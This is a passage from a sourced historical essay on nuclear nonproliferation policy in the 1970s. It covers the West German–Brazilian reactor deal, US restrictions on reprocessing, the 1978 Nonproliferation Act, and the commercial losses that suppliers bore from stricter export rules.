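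Meanwhile, Brazil was complaining about the delay. In late March the Americans told Bonn that Carter would soon make a major statement on nonproliferation and asked for a reaction within 72 hours. Schmidt took this as an ultimatum. He announced on 30 March that the sale would go ahead, and the next day told Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state, "We cannot subject the implementation of our treaties to the consent of third parties." He approved sending the blueprints and specified that they be sent before Carter spoke.

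Carter's statement on 7 April turned out to be conciliatory. He said that he was not trying to impose his will on countries such as West Germany, and a week later he wrote to Schmidt suggesting that they stop arguing about Brazil until they could meet. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, argues from several cases of the 1970s that governments were most likely to give up fuel-making plants when they believed that their relationship with Washington depended on it. He is writing about buyers, but the point seems to apply to sellers too. Schmidt had gambled that the United States needed West Germany too much to punish it, and he was right that the alliance was not at stake.

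### The arguments on each side

West German diplomats relied first on the promise of civilian technology in Article IV of the NPT. West Germany was a member and Brazil was not, so the Americans questioned whether the article could justify this sale. Nye replied more broadly that India had shown the treaty no longer sufficed. He wanted suppliers to stop exporting reprocessing plants and technology until they had studied the problem further.

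The German case on safeguards was stronger. In February 1976 the IAEA's board had approved an agreement with both countries, the first to place enrichment under safeguards in a country outside the NPT. It covered the plants, material and technology that West Germany supplied. Schmidt told American journalists that Brazil had accepted "even greater duties" than it would have as a member of the treaty. That was true of the technology, which the treaty's safeguards article does not cover. But Brazil, unlike a member, could still run facilities of its own design without inspectors. Kissinger and his adviser Helmut Sonnenfeldt had also pointed out in 1976 that the agreement provided no sanctions if Brazil threw its German partners out.

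Genscher answered Carter on existing contracts with "Pacta sunt servanda", or agreements must be kept. West Germany depended on exports and feared damaging its reputation as a reliable supplier. Its diplomats also argued that cancelling would discriminate against developing countries, and Genscher called the American approach "technological colonialism". Christopher replied that the United States would be willing to discriminate if that prevented a nuclear catastrophe.

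Many West Germans suspected that Washington wanted the contract for American companies. Hermes had written in 1975 that if Bonn gave way, "We cannot exclude the possibility that the Americans would ultimately step in." The suspicion was reasonable, since Bechtel had offered Brazil an enrichment plant that year. But the State Department had blocked the offer, which suggests that it was not trying to win the business. By April 1977, according to the CIA, most of Schmidt's officials accepted that the American concern was genuine. So did Schmidt, although he later told the Italian prime minister that much of American industry and politics also had a competitive interest.

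### The Dutch and the fuel

The Urenco partners had a second chance to object, because the German reactors would need imported fuel until Brazil's jet-nozzle plant was ready. In October 1976 Urenco's joint government committee agreed to supply it. Two months later the Dutch government changed its mind because it did not want to play even an indirect part in the deal, and at first it demanded that Brazil join the NPT. According to Bandarra, the Dutch also had a commercial motive, as they feared that American retaliation might endanger the enrichment plant Urenco planned at Almelo, in the Netherlands.

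Britain and the Netherlands were also worried about what would happen to plutonium from the used fuel. The IAEA's statute allowed for international storage, but no such system existed, and Brazil would not accept a store on its territory that was not subject to Brazilian law. In 1978 the three Urenco governments settled on a store in Brazil under West German supervision, with access for Britain and the Netherlands on request. Brazil also promised to seek West Germany's consent before exporting any reprocessed material.

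The Dutch had won real conditions but had also convinced Schmidt that Urenco was an unreliable partner. He said he would not let the Dutch parliament reduce West Germany to "a third-rate country".

### The renunciation of June 1977

In mid-June 1977 the West German government announced that it would not export any more reprocessing plants or technology. Schmidt assured Carter that "existing contracts and their application will not be affected", which protected the sale to Brazil. The announcement did not cover enrichment.

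Iran was the customer most affected. West Germany had signed a nuclear treaty with the Shah's government on 4 July 1976, and Kraftwerk Union was to build two reactors in Iran. The published treaty did not mention enrichment or reprocessing. According to the Wilson Center's *West Germany's Secret Nuclear Assistance to Iran*, the two sides had moved these to a secret exchange of letters, in which West Germany declared itself "prepared to co-operate with Iran in these areas" in ten years at the earliest. The Shah had offered large orders in return.

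Hilfrich writes that Bonn silently dropped its plans with Iran after the June announcement, while the Wilson Center's account dates the lapse of the treaty with Iran to the 1979 revolution. Both can be true if Bonn gave up the promise of reprocessing but went on with the reactors. Either way, West Germany lost little at the time by the renunciation. The result was awkward in the same way as that of France's moratorium, because Iran lost a plant even though it belonged to the NPT, while Brazil, which had rejected the NPT, kept one.

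Some historians believe Bonn made this concession more because of France than because of the United States. Giscard warned Schmidt in May 1977 that France did not want to become West Germany's "accomplice" if the reprocessing technology going to Brazil turned out to be French in origin. Jean-Marie Soutou, of the French foreign ministry, suggested that Bonn stop defending such exports as a matter of principle and halt new ones in practice. French officials welcomed the June announcement as a sign of "convergence".

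But the Americans had asked for a moratorium first, and they had more leverage. Deliveries of American uranium to Europe had stopped, and Washington did not promise until April 1977 to resume them within six weeks. Still, American pressure had failed for a year, and Carter's public demands had made any concession harder for Schmidt to defend at home. Genscher had told the Americans in March that his government could be more flexible if it did not seem to be acting under American pressure. A request from Paris avoided that problem. France's own moratorium of December 1976 had also removed the most likely competitor for future sales, so West Germany could stop selling reprocessing plants without losing the business to the French. Most plausibly, Washington proposed the moratorium and France made it acceptable, although no document that Hilfrich cites settles the question.

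France and Britain kept pressing Bonn to go further. In July 1978, the French foreign minister told his American, British and West German colleagues of a "delay" in the sale to Pakistan. David Owen, the British foreign secretary, then suggested that West Germany reconsider its contract with Brazil, but Genscher declined. Later that year Giscard claimed to have evidence that Brazil wanted a bomb. Schmidt, who had already called the possible spread of nuclear weapons to South America "a matter for the Americans", kept the contract.

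### What Brazil received

Carter could not stop the programme, but Brazil's financial problems had sharply reduced it by the end of the 1970s and, in Hilfrich's judgement, effectively halted it. The jet nozzle enrichment method never became a commercial process. Brazil never received the full fuel cycle it had been promised, and in 1978 it started its own separate programme outside safeguards.

West Germany considerably strained its diplomatic relations by defending a contract for eight reactors, and most of the business never came. Only Angra 2 has ever produced electricity, joining the grid in 2000 after 24 years of construction. Angra 3 was still unfinished in 2025, and the other six never got beyond the planning stage, according to DW's *Controversial German-Brazilian nuclear agreement turns 50* (2025).

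The agreement is still in force, although Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. It renews automatically every five years unless one side gives notice a year ahead. The German government confirmed in the Bundestag's *Zum deutsch-brasilianischen Atomabkommen und anderen Atomabkommen und zur staatlichen Förderung von Atomexporten* (2014) that it could give notice without a vote in parliament. Ministries examined giving notice in 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed that November, and the deadline of 18 November passed. The agreement therefore runs until November 2030 unless the two governments agree to end it sooner.

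The Social Democrats, Schmidt's party and now a partner in Friedrich Merz's government, want to replace the nuclear agreement with Brazil with cooperation on renewable energy. When Merz met President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in April 2026, the two governments concentrated on trade, defence and climate, according to *Germany and Brazil are forging closer bonds* (2026). Brazil is also looking elsewhere for new nuclear technology. In May 2026 it was negotiating a cooperation agreement with Russia that could include floating power stations, the Russian ambassador said in Interfax's *Russia, Brazil plan to sign new agreement on collaborating in nuclear energy* (2026).

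## What business did the United States itself give up?

The United States gave up exports of enrichment and reprocessing plants, and then the commercial reprocessing of its own used fuel. After passing a law in 1978, it also refused, with exceptions, to sell reactors and fuel to countries that would not accept full-scope safeguards. The most visible loss was a $270 million reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, which never opened. American reactor builders lost much of their export business in the same years, but most of the fall in their market share came before the 1978 law. After it, orders collapsed for all suppliers.

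### The first refusals

American companies could not sell reprocessing plants abroad even before India's test, as South Korea discovered in 1972. The restriction cost them little while buyers wanted only reactors, but it mattered more once a competitor offered reactors and sensitive plants together, as West Germany did in Brazil. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) found that American policy contributed to the failure to win reactor orders in Brazil and Iran between 1975 and 1977.

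As a condition of selling reactors to Iran, Washington wanted a veto over any transfer of used fuel for reprocessing, and Iran objected. Without an agreement between the two governments, no American company could sell Iran a reactor, and Iran ordered six from West Germany and France. In a review required by Congress, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), GAO judged that these reactors would probably never be finished, because Iran's new government meant to end the programme. The lost orders were therefore worth less than they had seemed.

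### Ford puts off reprocessing at home

In mid-1976, two of President Ford's senior advisers, Scowcroft and Cannon (1976), were still recommending work on a programme to support reprocessing in the United States. By September the administration was divided. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Scowcroft, Cannon and Lynn gave Ford four options, ranging from keeping the existing policy to opposing reprocessing everywhere. Ford chose the third, under which reprocessing would go ahead, at home or abroad, only if its safety, safeguards and economic benefits could be clearly demonstrated. The government would help pay for a large demonstration.

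One argument for this choice was consistency. Washington was asking South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan and Iran to do without the kind of plants it expected to build itself. Changing its own policy would remove their grounds for complaining that the Americans wanted to deny them "capabilities and benefits that we were exploiting ourselves".

The American reprocessing industry was also already in poor shape. According to a critical history of the policy published by the American public broadcaster PBS, one plant's owners gave up when regulators required earthquake protection, and another company abandoned a pilot-sized plant without ever running it. The remaining plant, Barnwell, belonged to Allied Chemical, Gulf Oil and Royal Dutch Shell. Ford's advisers told him that uncertainty about costs, safeguards and regulation had stalled the industry, and that nuclear power could manage without reprocessing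 for at least ten to twenty years. They estimated that a government-backed demonstration would cost more than $1 billion through 1985, and warned that critics might call it a bailout of Barnwell's owners.

Ford announced his decision on 28 October 1976, five days before the presidential election, in a campaign speech at Portsmouth, Ohio. In *Statement on Nuclear Policy*, Ford (1976) said that "avoidance of proliferation must take precedence over economic interests." He put off commercial reprocessing at home and asked every supplier to avoid new exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology for at least three years. Customers that accepted these limits would get binding American promises of reactor fuel.

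The offer of fuel had an obvious weakness, because the United States was still not taking new enrichment orders. Ford wanted to expand the government's plant at Portsmouth, but Congress had given him only limited and temporary authority to do so. He acknowledged in the same statement that the United States now supplied less than half of the world's reactor exports, so it could not control the trade alone.

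### Carter makes the delay indefinite

Jimmy Carter had already gone further in a San Diego speech that September, promising to stop Barnwell until the country needed it and it was safe, and then to let it run only under multinational control. Martinez (2002), in *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy*, sees this partly as campaign politics. Opposing reprocessing appealed to environmentalists, and Carter could still assure the industry that he supported nuclear reactors.

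On 7 April 1977, President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely. The Barnwell plant would receive "neither Federal encouragement nor funding" (Carter, 1977, *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review*). He also delayed the commercial use of breeder reactors, which are designed to produce more plutonium than they consume and need reprocessing to recover it. He continued the embargo on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. In return, he promised more American enrichment capacity, a law that would let the government guarantee fuel deliveries, and an international study of safer fuel cycles.

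As a measure of what the deferral cost Barnwell's owners, the $270 million price of the plant leaves out whatever it might have earned. Even without Carter's deferral, though, the owners could not simply have opened the plant. Ford's advisers had expected that just starting it up would require government help. Commercial reprocessing did not return even after President Reagan reversed the policy in 1981, which Clements (2024), in *Tribute to Jimmy Carter*, blames on financial and technical obstacles. Clements campaigns against the use of plutonium, but the long absence of private investors supports his explanation. Carter ended Barnwell's best chance of a rescue, but the plant may well have failed anyway.

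The United States also gave up a possible export business. One option Ford rejected was to build reprocessing capacity partly to serve foreign customers, much as France was doing at La Hague.

### The 1978 Act

Congress had been considering stricter export laws since before Ford's speech. Ford had warned that foreign customers feared "arbitrary new controls imposed well after a long-term agreement". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which Carter signed in March 1978, largely confirmed this fear by changing the terms on which the United States would supply countries that already had American reactors and fuel contracts.

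A major export now had to pass through several stages:

1. The executive branch, led by the State Department, judged whether the export would harm American defence and security.
2. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which is independent of the president, decided whether the export met the criteria in the law.
3. If the NRC could not approve a licence, the president could authorise the export himself. He had to find that withholding it would seriously damage nonproliferation or otherwise endanger American security.
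4. Congress could overrule the president if a majority in each chamber voted to do so.

The most demanding criterion required full-scope safeguards for any buyer without nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt this rule until 1992, so for fourteen years American companies faced a condition that many of their competitors did not. The Act allowed a grace period for applications made before 10 September 1979 if the first shipment was due before 10 March 1980.

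Another criterion gave the United States a veto over the reprocessing of fuel it had supplied. Most existing agreements already included this veto, but the Act extended it in future ones to fuel from other suppliers, such as France or the Soviet Union, if it was used in an American-built reactor. A country that bought a single reactor could therefore give the United States a say over its used fuel for decades.

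The president also had to try to renegotiate existing agreements to include these and other new conditions, and to "vigorously seek" to apply them to past exports. But for most countries, Congress set no deadline and no penalty for refusing. The administration started with the governments most likely to agree, hoping early successes would put pressure on the rest. By early 1981 it had revised its agreements with Australia, Canada, Indonesia and the IAEA, none of which GAO considered a serious proliferation concern. Agreements with 17 other countries remained unchanged.

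Buyers faced the new restrictions at once but got very little of the promised help. Congress had meant to soften the conditions with guaranteed fuel, but a worldwide surplus of enrichment soon made the guarantee less valuable. The United States had also offered to store limited amounts of foreign used fuel, which would have given customers an alternative to reprocessing, but it did little to carry out the offer.

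### Europe agrees to "discuss"

The Act treated Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, more severely. Euratom's agreements with the United States, dating from 1958 to 1960, gave Washington no general veto over reprocessing. Congress gave Euratom one month to agree to renegotiate or lose American supplies. Euratom depended on the United States for all its highly enriched research fuel and about half its fuel for power stations, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Confidence on supply of uranium*. It still let the deadline pass, and the exports stopped.

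In July 1978 Euratom offered to "discuss" the agreements, provided that reprocessing was excluded until Carter's international study had finished. Washington accepted and resumed exports. The State Department ruled that these discussions counted as "negotiations" under the Act, while Euratom maintained that it had not begun to negotiate. Gerard Smith, Carter's ambassador for nonproliferation, had already warned Carter in *Letter From Ambassador-at-Large and Special Representative for Non-Proliferation Matters Smith* that the Europeans were using the study to put off hard decisions and that they resented the American demands. Presidents extended Euratom's exemption in 1980 and 1981, though Euratom had still not agreed to renegotiate.

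Chancellor Helmut Schmidt called the Act an "unfriendly act" and a "breach of law". His legal objection had merit, since Washington was threatening to withhold fuel unless its partners reopened signed agreements. He had defended the contract with Brazil on the same principle a year earlier. But Hilfrich notes that Carter applied the Act leniently, and the Europeans gave up almost nothing under it.

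Other governments' objections depended on their own commercial interests. Britain broadly supported American aims, but most of the potential customers for its reprocessing plant would need American permission to send their fuel there. Japan, which had few energy sources of its own, wanted terms at least as good as Europe's. French officials argued that refusing to sell technology might push countries to develop it themselves, and that a government that wanted a bomb would build a special plant for the purpose.

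The Americans had hoped that Carter's study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, would provide a technical case against plutonium fuel. The study ended in February 1980. It found no fuel cycle whose design could by itself prevent a determined government from making weapons, and it did not recommend that other countries abandon reprocessing. Euratom and the United States remained as divided over reprocessing as before, and Euratom had gained nearly two years of uninterrupted supply.

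### Fuel for Tarapur

India was a harder test. The United States had helped build the Tarapur power station, near Bombay, and promised in a 1963 agreement to supply all its fuel. In return, India had promised to use only American fuel there, and Tarapur was under safeguards. But India would not open its other nuclear plants to inspectors, so it could not meet the Act's new standard.

Carter first used his power to override the NRC on Tarapur in 1978, when he authorised the export of 7,638 kilograms of low-enriched uranium (American Presidency Project's *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*). The larger dispute was over two further applications, from September 1978 and August 1979, for a total of 39,718 kilograms. India submitted both before the September 1979 deadline, but by March 1980 the fuel had not left the United States.

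The State Department argued that the grace period still applied, because the first shipments had been "reasonably planned" to take place in time and nobody had applied early to evade the rule. The NRC commissioners disagreed. In May 1980 they voted 4–0 that they could not issue the licences, and recorded that the absent fifth member would have voted the same way. The law was unclear, and in a similar case about fuel for Spain, the NRC's own legal staff had called the status of the March date "an extremely close question".

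Carter approved the exports on 19 June. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter 1980), he insisted that the grace period covered them and that he was making no exception to full-scope safeguards. His practical reasons were more persuasive. If the United States stopped deliveries, India could say that Washington had broken the 1963 agreement and that India was free to reprocess the American fuel it had already used. Supplying more fuel would keep the used fuel under American control. Carter also wanted better relations with India after the revolution in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

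Opponents in Congress replied that the sale would encourage other countries to refuse inspections, since India had done so and was still getting its fuel. Supporters thought critics were punishing India for its ties with the Soviet Union. The foreign affairs committees in both chambers voted against the shipment. On 18 September the full House rejected it by 298 to 98. Six days later the Senate allowed it by 48 to 46, after Carter telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

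The Ford administration had reasoned that customers who needed American fuel would have a reason to keep their promises. But at Tarapur the United States also depended on India, which held years' worth of used American fuel that Washington needed India's cooperation to control. Pakistani officials complained that Washington had cut off aid to their country over its nuclear programme while continuing to send uranium to India, which had tested a nuclear device.

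### How much business did the law cost?

American companies did lose ground abroad. GAO published yearly figures for reactor exports outside the Communist countries, measured by the amount of electricity the reactors could produce. They give the following averages:

| Period | All exports, megawatts a year | American exports, megawatts a year | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–73 | 6,236 | 5,361 | 86% |
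| 1974–77 | 8,600 | 3,864 | 45% |
| 1978–80 | 3,258 | 1,260 | 39% |

The American share had halved before the Act. After 1978 American exports fell by another two-thirds, but the whole market shrank by nearly as much. If American companies had kept their 45 per cent share, they would have exported only about 1,460 megawatts a year, around 200 more than they did. Over three years, that difference adds up to less than one large reactor. The shrinking market therefore accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the fall after 1977.

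Suppliers sold only twelve reactors in those three years, so a single contract could change the shares considerably. The calculation also doesn't show whether earlier American policy had helped to reduce the share from 86 to 45 per cent. That policy probably did contribute in Brazil and Iran. But Spain bought West German reactors because the financing was better, and General Electric lost a sale in South Africa after its partnership with a European company broke up. Several of the new competitors had learned the business by buying American licences.

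The law did not cause the wider slump either. Forecasts of nuclear growth had been falling since 1973, and in the United States, where the export rules did not apply, companies had recently cancelled six reactors and ordered none.

The clearest case of a sale lost to the Act was in Argentina. Combustion Engineering, an American company, was a leading contender to supply the reactor vessel and other parts for a West German-built power station. Argentina had not accepted full-scope safeguards, and while the two governments looked for a solution, the contract went to a West German company. Industry officials put the loss at $60 million and 200 jobs for three years. An American company was never likely to supply the reactor itself, worth an estimated $1.6 billion, because it used heavy water and no American company made that type.

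South Korea, by contrast, had joined the NPT, and it ordered four reactors from Westinghouse after the Act. The two it bought in 1979 were worth about $1.4 billion in exports. But the Koreans insisted on the right to cancel if American export licences came late. Taiwan had bought all six of its existing reactors from American companies without asking for international bids. When it invited bids for two more in 1980, it required each bidder's government to promise the export licences and forty years of fuel.

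These clauses are better evidence of a loss of trust than the complaints of American manufacturers, who had an interest in blaming the law. They also fit the licensing record. The government issued most licences for minor items on time but was late with the great majority of those for reactors and other major exports.

The Commerce Department fairly criticized attempts to isolate the effect of the Act. Buyers weigh price, credit, technology and politics together, so the more reasons they have to look elsewhere, the harder it is to attribute a lost sale to any one of them. An export rule could change several decisions without being the main reason for any of them. GAO accepted that American companies were at "some disadvantage" but could not quantify it.

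In enrichment, where the government was the seller, the damage to trust probably mattered more. By the mid-1980s, planned foreign plants would be able to meet all the foreign demand then under contract to the Department of Energy. Some customers cited the Act's licensing delays when they cancelled American contracts. But most of the decisions that had made them nervous came before the Act, especially the decision to stop taking new orders in 1974. Buyers could also leave more easily because they no longer needed as much fuel as they had ordered.

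### Did other countries follow the American example?

Carter hoped that if the United States gave up reprocessing, other governments would reconsider it. Ford's advisers had correctly predicted in 1976 that even outright American opposition was unlikely to stop France, West Germany or Britain from reprocessing. Carter himself said he did not want to prevent countries with existing plants from using them. GAO (1980) reported that many other countries were continuing despite American policy. It also found that deferring reprocessing had unintentionally held back American research into better safeguards for reprocessing plants, which other countries were still building.

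The American example looks more successful when judged by exports. France stopped new sales of reprocessing plants less than two months after Ford asked for a pause, and West Germany followed in June 1977. But both had other reasons to stop, and neither gave up reprocessing at home, which would have been a bigger sacrifice.

There is also little evidence that any of the four countries Ford's advisers had hoped to persuade changed its plans because of Barnwell. By the time Ford spoke, South Korea and Taiwan had agreed to forgo reprocessing under direct American pressure, and France had turned down Iran. Pakistan carried on with its plans. American restraint may have made it easier for these governments to accept a refusal.

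*Political implications of US nuclear-export-policy development*, a Kent State University thesis, argues that Washington should have built agreement at home and abroad before setting such a controversial policy. Kaiser (1978), in *Great nuclear debate*, also criticised the Americans for acting alone, but credited them with forcing other governments to re-examine rules that were no longer adequate. But France and West Germany had resisted quieter American requests for more than a year before they announced their moratoria, so reaching agreement first might have taken a long time.

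A rival theory, which the GAO had argued in an earlier report, was that the United States could best promote nonproliferation by remaining the dominant seller and attaching strict conditions. On this view, it lost some influence with every customer that left for a European supplier. That loss was real, but sales gave Washington less control than the theory assumed. India bought all the fuel for its Tarapur reactors from the United States, yet when India refused the new conditions, Carter decided that he had to keep selling.

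## How large were the losses, and who got the business instead?

The price of a nuclear contract is a poor guide to what a supplier loses by giving it up. In December 1973 Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state company, and an Italian partner sold Argentina a power reactor for an estimated $420 million. *Past CANDU Sales* (1996), a critical history from the Canadian campaign group CCNR, puts AECL's share at $150 million, including $56 million for Argentine goods and services. The contract allowed for no more than 25 per cent inflation, but prices in Argentina rose by 300 per cent. According to Bratt's *CANDU or CANDON'T* (1998), Canada lost over C$130 million on the project. It would quite possibly have saved money by cancelling the contract in 1974.

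The gross contract value is the full price a buyer agrees to pay. Most of it covers wages, materials and interest, and the rest is the profit a supplier forgoes by cancelling. Termination costs are what the supplier has already spent, plus anything it owes others for stopping. The true loss is how much less the supplier earned than it would have by going ahead. This depends on whether the buyer would have kept paying, and on what other work the supplier found for its engineers.

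Suppliers rarely disclosed the profit they expected, so the surviving figures are mostly prices and costs:

| Deal | Known value | What the supplier gave up | Compensation | What the supplier kept or sold later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France–South Korea, reprocessing plant | $4 million spent by mid-1975 | The whole plant | No payment on record | Two power reactors, in service 1988–89 |
| France–Pakistan, reprocessing plant | Price unknown | The equipment and further help | 650 million francs in credit to Pakistan | Reprocessing services at La Hague; three minesweepers for 1,300 million francs |
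| West Germany–Brazil, full fuel cycle | DM 12 billion | Nothing | None | The contract, though only one of the reactors has ever run |
| West Germany–Iran, reprocessing | No price set | A promise to cooperate after ten years | None on record | Orders for two reactors, until the 1979 revolution |
| United States, Barnwell plant | $270 million | Commercial reprocessing | No federal funding | Reactor and fuel exports, on stricter terms |
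| Canada–India and Pakistan | About C$22.5 million in cancelled exports | All nuclear supplies | None | Seven power reactors sold to other countries, 1978–96 |

The only compensation on record went to a buyer, Pakistan. France benefited in the South Korean case because South Korea later bought French reactors, as American officials had feared in 1975. In the early 1980s, the French company Framatome began work on two reactors at Ulchin, each of about 950 megawatts.

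Gall valued the reactors for Brazil at about $1 billion each. At a similar price, the Ulchin order was worth several hundred times the $4 million that Saint-Gobain had spent on the reprocessing plant. France may have won the order for other reasons, since South Korea was already buying American and Canadian reactors and could bargain better if it had a third supplier. But France clearly had not lost the South Korean market by giving up the reprocessing plant.

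### DM 12 billion in proportion

The Brazilian contract was far larger than anything else in the table. Bandarra repeats a claim that it was the largest single export in German history. Its DM 12 billion, spread over 15 years, comes to DM 0.8 billion a year, compared with West Germany's total output of roughly DM 1,000 billion in 1975. The comparison figures for exports and industrial turnover come from the Federal Statistical Office's *Statistical Compass 1976* (1976).

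| West Germany in 1975 | DM billion | DM 0.8 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Exports | 221.6 | 0.36% |
| Industrial turnover | 734 | 0.11% |
| National output | about 1,000 | about 0.08% |

Even the whole contract, which Bonn kept, therefore came to less than 0.1 per cent of West German output. The loss from cancelling would probably have been smaller still, because some of the workers and materials would have gone into other products. The DM 12 billion figure also depended on Brazil taking all eight reactors. Gall put the reactors' value at only $2 billion if Brazil bought two. And Washington mainly wanted Bonn to withhold the enrichment and reprocessing plants, which made up little of the total. However, the calculation leaves out the damage German officials feared most, that other customers would stop trusting West German companies.

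The contract mattered far more to Kraftwerk Union, because Brazil had placed half of the foreign reactor orders West German industry had received since 1968. Unemployment had also risen from 149,000 in 1970 to 1.07 million in 1975. The 20,000 nuclear jobs the CIA thought at risk were less than 0.1 per cent of the workforce, but losing them would have increased the number of unemployed by about 2 per cent. Schmidt brought figures on these jobs to his meeting with Cyrus Vance in March 1977. "For me personally, this aspect is extraordinarily important," he said, according to Hilfrich.

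### What Canada's stricter rules cost

Canada tightened its export rules before its competitors. In December 1974 the cabinet approved eight conditions. Buyers had to pledge not to make any nuclear explosive, including a "peaceful" one. They also needed Canada's consent to reprocess Canadian fuel, enrich uranium above 20 per cent or pass Canadian supplies to another country. In December 1976 Canada limited reactor sales to countries that had joined the NPT or accepted full-scope safeguards.

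Existing customers had to accept new terms too. Canada renegotiated its agreements with South Korea and Argentina, ended nuclear assistance to India and Pakistan, and suspended uranium shipments to Japan and the European Community.

Bratt lists the exports that Canada cancelled:

- C$12 million of heavy water
- a C$6 million turbogenerator for India
- a C$3.5 million plant to make reactor fuel in Pakistan
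- just over C$1 million of spare parts

Together they come to about C$22.5 million, roughly a sixth of what Canada lost by going through with its Argentine sale. Bratt also counts C$6.7 million in loans that Canada froze and C$8 million that it required borrowers to repay at once. Canada kept or recovered that money, so these are not losses in the same sense, although the frozen loans would probably have paid for some Canadian equipment.

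The later sales Canada might have made are harder to value. Bratt mentions heavy water and parts for India's own reactors, a second reactor for Pakistan and a possible sale to Japan. India turned partly to the Soviet Union but took over much of the work itself. According to CCNR, AECL had given India the design of a 200-megawatt reactor for free. By 1996 India was running six more reactors modelled on the Canadian type.

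### Argentina's second order

The clearest case of undercutting came in 1979, when Argentina was choosing a supplier for its next power reactor, Atucha II. Canada offered a low price but required full-scope safeguards, which would have opened all of Argentina's nuclear facilities to inspectors. *Building a 745 MWe pressure-vessel PHWR in the Argentine* (Golan, Pieroni and Fischer, 1982) records that Argentina signed a letter of intent with Kraftwerk Union in October 1979 and the main contracts in May 1980. Argentina also bought a heavy-water plant from the Swiss company Sulzer. Both purchases came under IAEA safeguards, but neither required full-scope safeguards.

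Gerard Smith, President Carter's nonproliferation ambassador, told Swiss officials that November that Argentina was prepared to pay half a billion dollars more for West German reactors to avoid Canada's conditions. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Australia* (1979) also records one official's reply that Argentina had little faith in the low Canadian bid because its earlier Canadian reactor had gone far over budget.

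Both sides had reasons to favour their own explanation, since Smith wanted the Swiss to demand stricter safeguards and the Swiss were defending a sale. The Swiss explanation is plausible, because AECL had tried to renegotiate its first contract and defective boilers had delayed that reactor by more than a year. Half a billion dollars is therefore probably the most that Argentina was willing to pay to avoid inspections, and the true figure may be much lower. But safeguards did matter. Tarnoff (1979) wrote in *Memorandum From the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Tarnoff)* that Argentina had split its order among several suppliers partly to escape the full-scope requirement, a strategy he called "divide and conquer".

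By the summer of 1979 Canada had already softened its terms, agreeing to transfer heavy-water technology without requiring Argentina to postpone its reprocessing programme. Carter's national security adviser called this "a serious defeat" for American policy (Brzezinski (1979), in *Memorandum from the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*). Canada still lost both orders. Its ministers had disagreed about whether to sell a reactor to a military government that tortured and killed its opponents, and the foreign minister had criticised Argentina's human rights record at the United Nations. Losing the second reactor order may have spared AECL some money, given what happened with the first.

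The Swiss argued that they had met every obligation under the NPT and the suppliers' guidelines. They also thought that if they asked for too much, Argentina could build a heavy-water plant alone and avoid all controls. They were willing to help make full-scope safeguards the norm for all suppliers in future, but would not reopen this deal. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Argentina to the Department of State* records Argentine officials complaining, correctly, that Washington was pressing Switzerland and West Germany to go beyond the guidelines.

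When Smith visited Buenos Aires in March 1980, he denied that the United States had pressured other suppliers or tried to block their sales. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* notes that a West German delegation was then in the city to complete the Atucha II negotiations. Smith's denial was accurate only in the narrow sense that he had asked for stricter conditions, not a ban. Earlier that month, a letter listed in *USA, Nukleare Transportbewilligungen und schweiz. Exporte nach Argentinien* (1980), from the Swiss diplomatic archive Dodis, had warned that the sales would affect how Washington handled Swiss requests for nuclear fuel.

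The United States later relaxed its own position. In 1983 it approved the sale of 143 tonnes of American-made heavy water, owned by West Germany, to Argentina, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Argentina had still not joined the NPT.

### South Africa chooses France

At the end of May 1976, South Africa's state power company, Eskom, chose an all-French group led by Framatome to build Koeberg, the country's first nuclear power station. The estimated cost was R875 million, or about $1 billion. The losing bidders were a group led by General Electric, with Swiss and Dutch partners, and Kraftwerk Union, which had joined with a South African company. The General Electric group had been the favourite until a week before the decision, according to Creamer Media's *The nuclear contract that rocked the Dutch* (2017).

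Eskom said the Dutch government had taken too long to grant credit guarantees and export permission. It also praised France's "realistic foreign policy" and said it had been able to agree with the French on long-term fuel supplies. The head of the Dutch company, Rijn-Schelde-Verolme, called the loss a national calamity that had deprived the Netherlands of 5,000 work years, or 1,000 jobs for five years.

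*The Politics of Nuclear Energy in Africa* instead attributes the decision to US congressional opposition to General Electric's part in the sale. Both explanations could be true, because a buyer could reasonably doubt that either government would let its companies finish the job. The United States had agreed in 1975 to supply Koeberg's fuel for 25 years. In 1978, Congress barred fuel exports to countries that refused full-scope safeguards, as South Africa did.

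Koeberg is weaker evidence than Atucha II of the cost of nonproliferation rules. Neither the Dutch nor the American government had formally refused the sale, and South Africa's racial policies made it controversial regardless of how the reactors might be used. But the French companies gained from their rivals' hesitation. They kept the contract despite protests from African governments and French opposition parties, and the two reactors began supplying electricity in 1984 and 1985, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in South Africa*.

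### When rivals do not follow

A supplier that set stricter conditions on its own could lose an order without changing what the buyer had to accept. Argentina got its reactor and heavy-water plant under the ordinary safeguards the suppliers had agreed on in London. The strict supplier then had a reason to weaken its terms before the next sale, as Canada did in 1979.

Reprocessing plants were different because France and West Germany had stopped new sales within a few months of each other. When Pakistan looked for another supplier in 1978, West Germany was no longer selling them.

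Canada's stricter rules did not ruin its export business in the long run. Bratt lists five power reactors sold before the 1976 rule and seven between 1978 and 1996, although the later period was longer. South Korea, which had accepted Canada's terms, bought three of the seven without needing cheap government loans. For the other four, Canada offered Romania and China several billion dollars in financing. Canada went almost a decade without a sale in the 1980s, and Bratt thinks losing the 1990 South Korean order could have ended the export programme.

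West Germany kept its Brazilian contract and won the Atucha II order, but neither had produced an operating reactor by August 1997. At that point, France had eight exported reactors in operation, Canada had seven and Germany had four.

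## Why did governments accept the losses?

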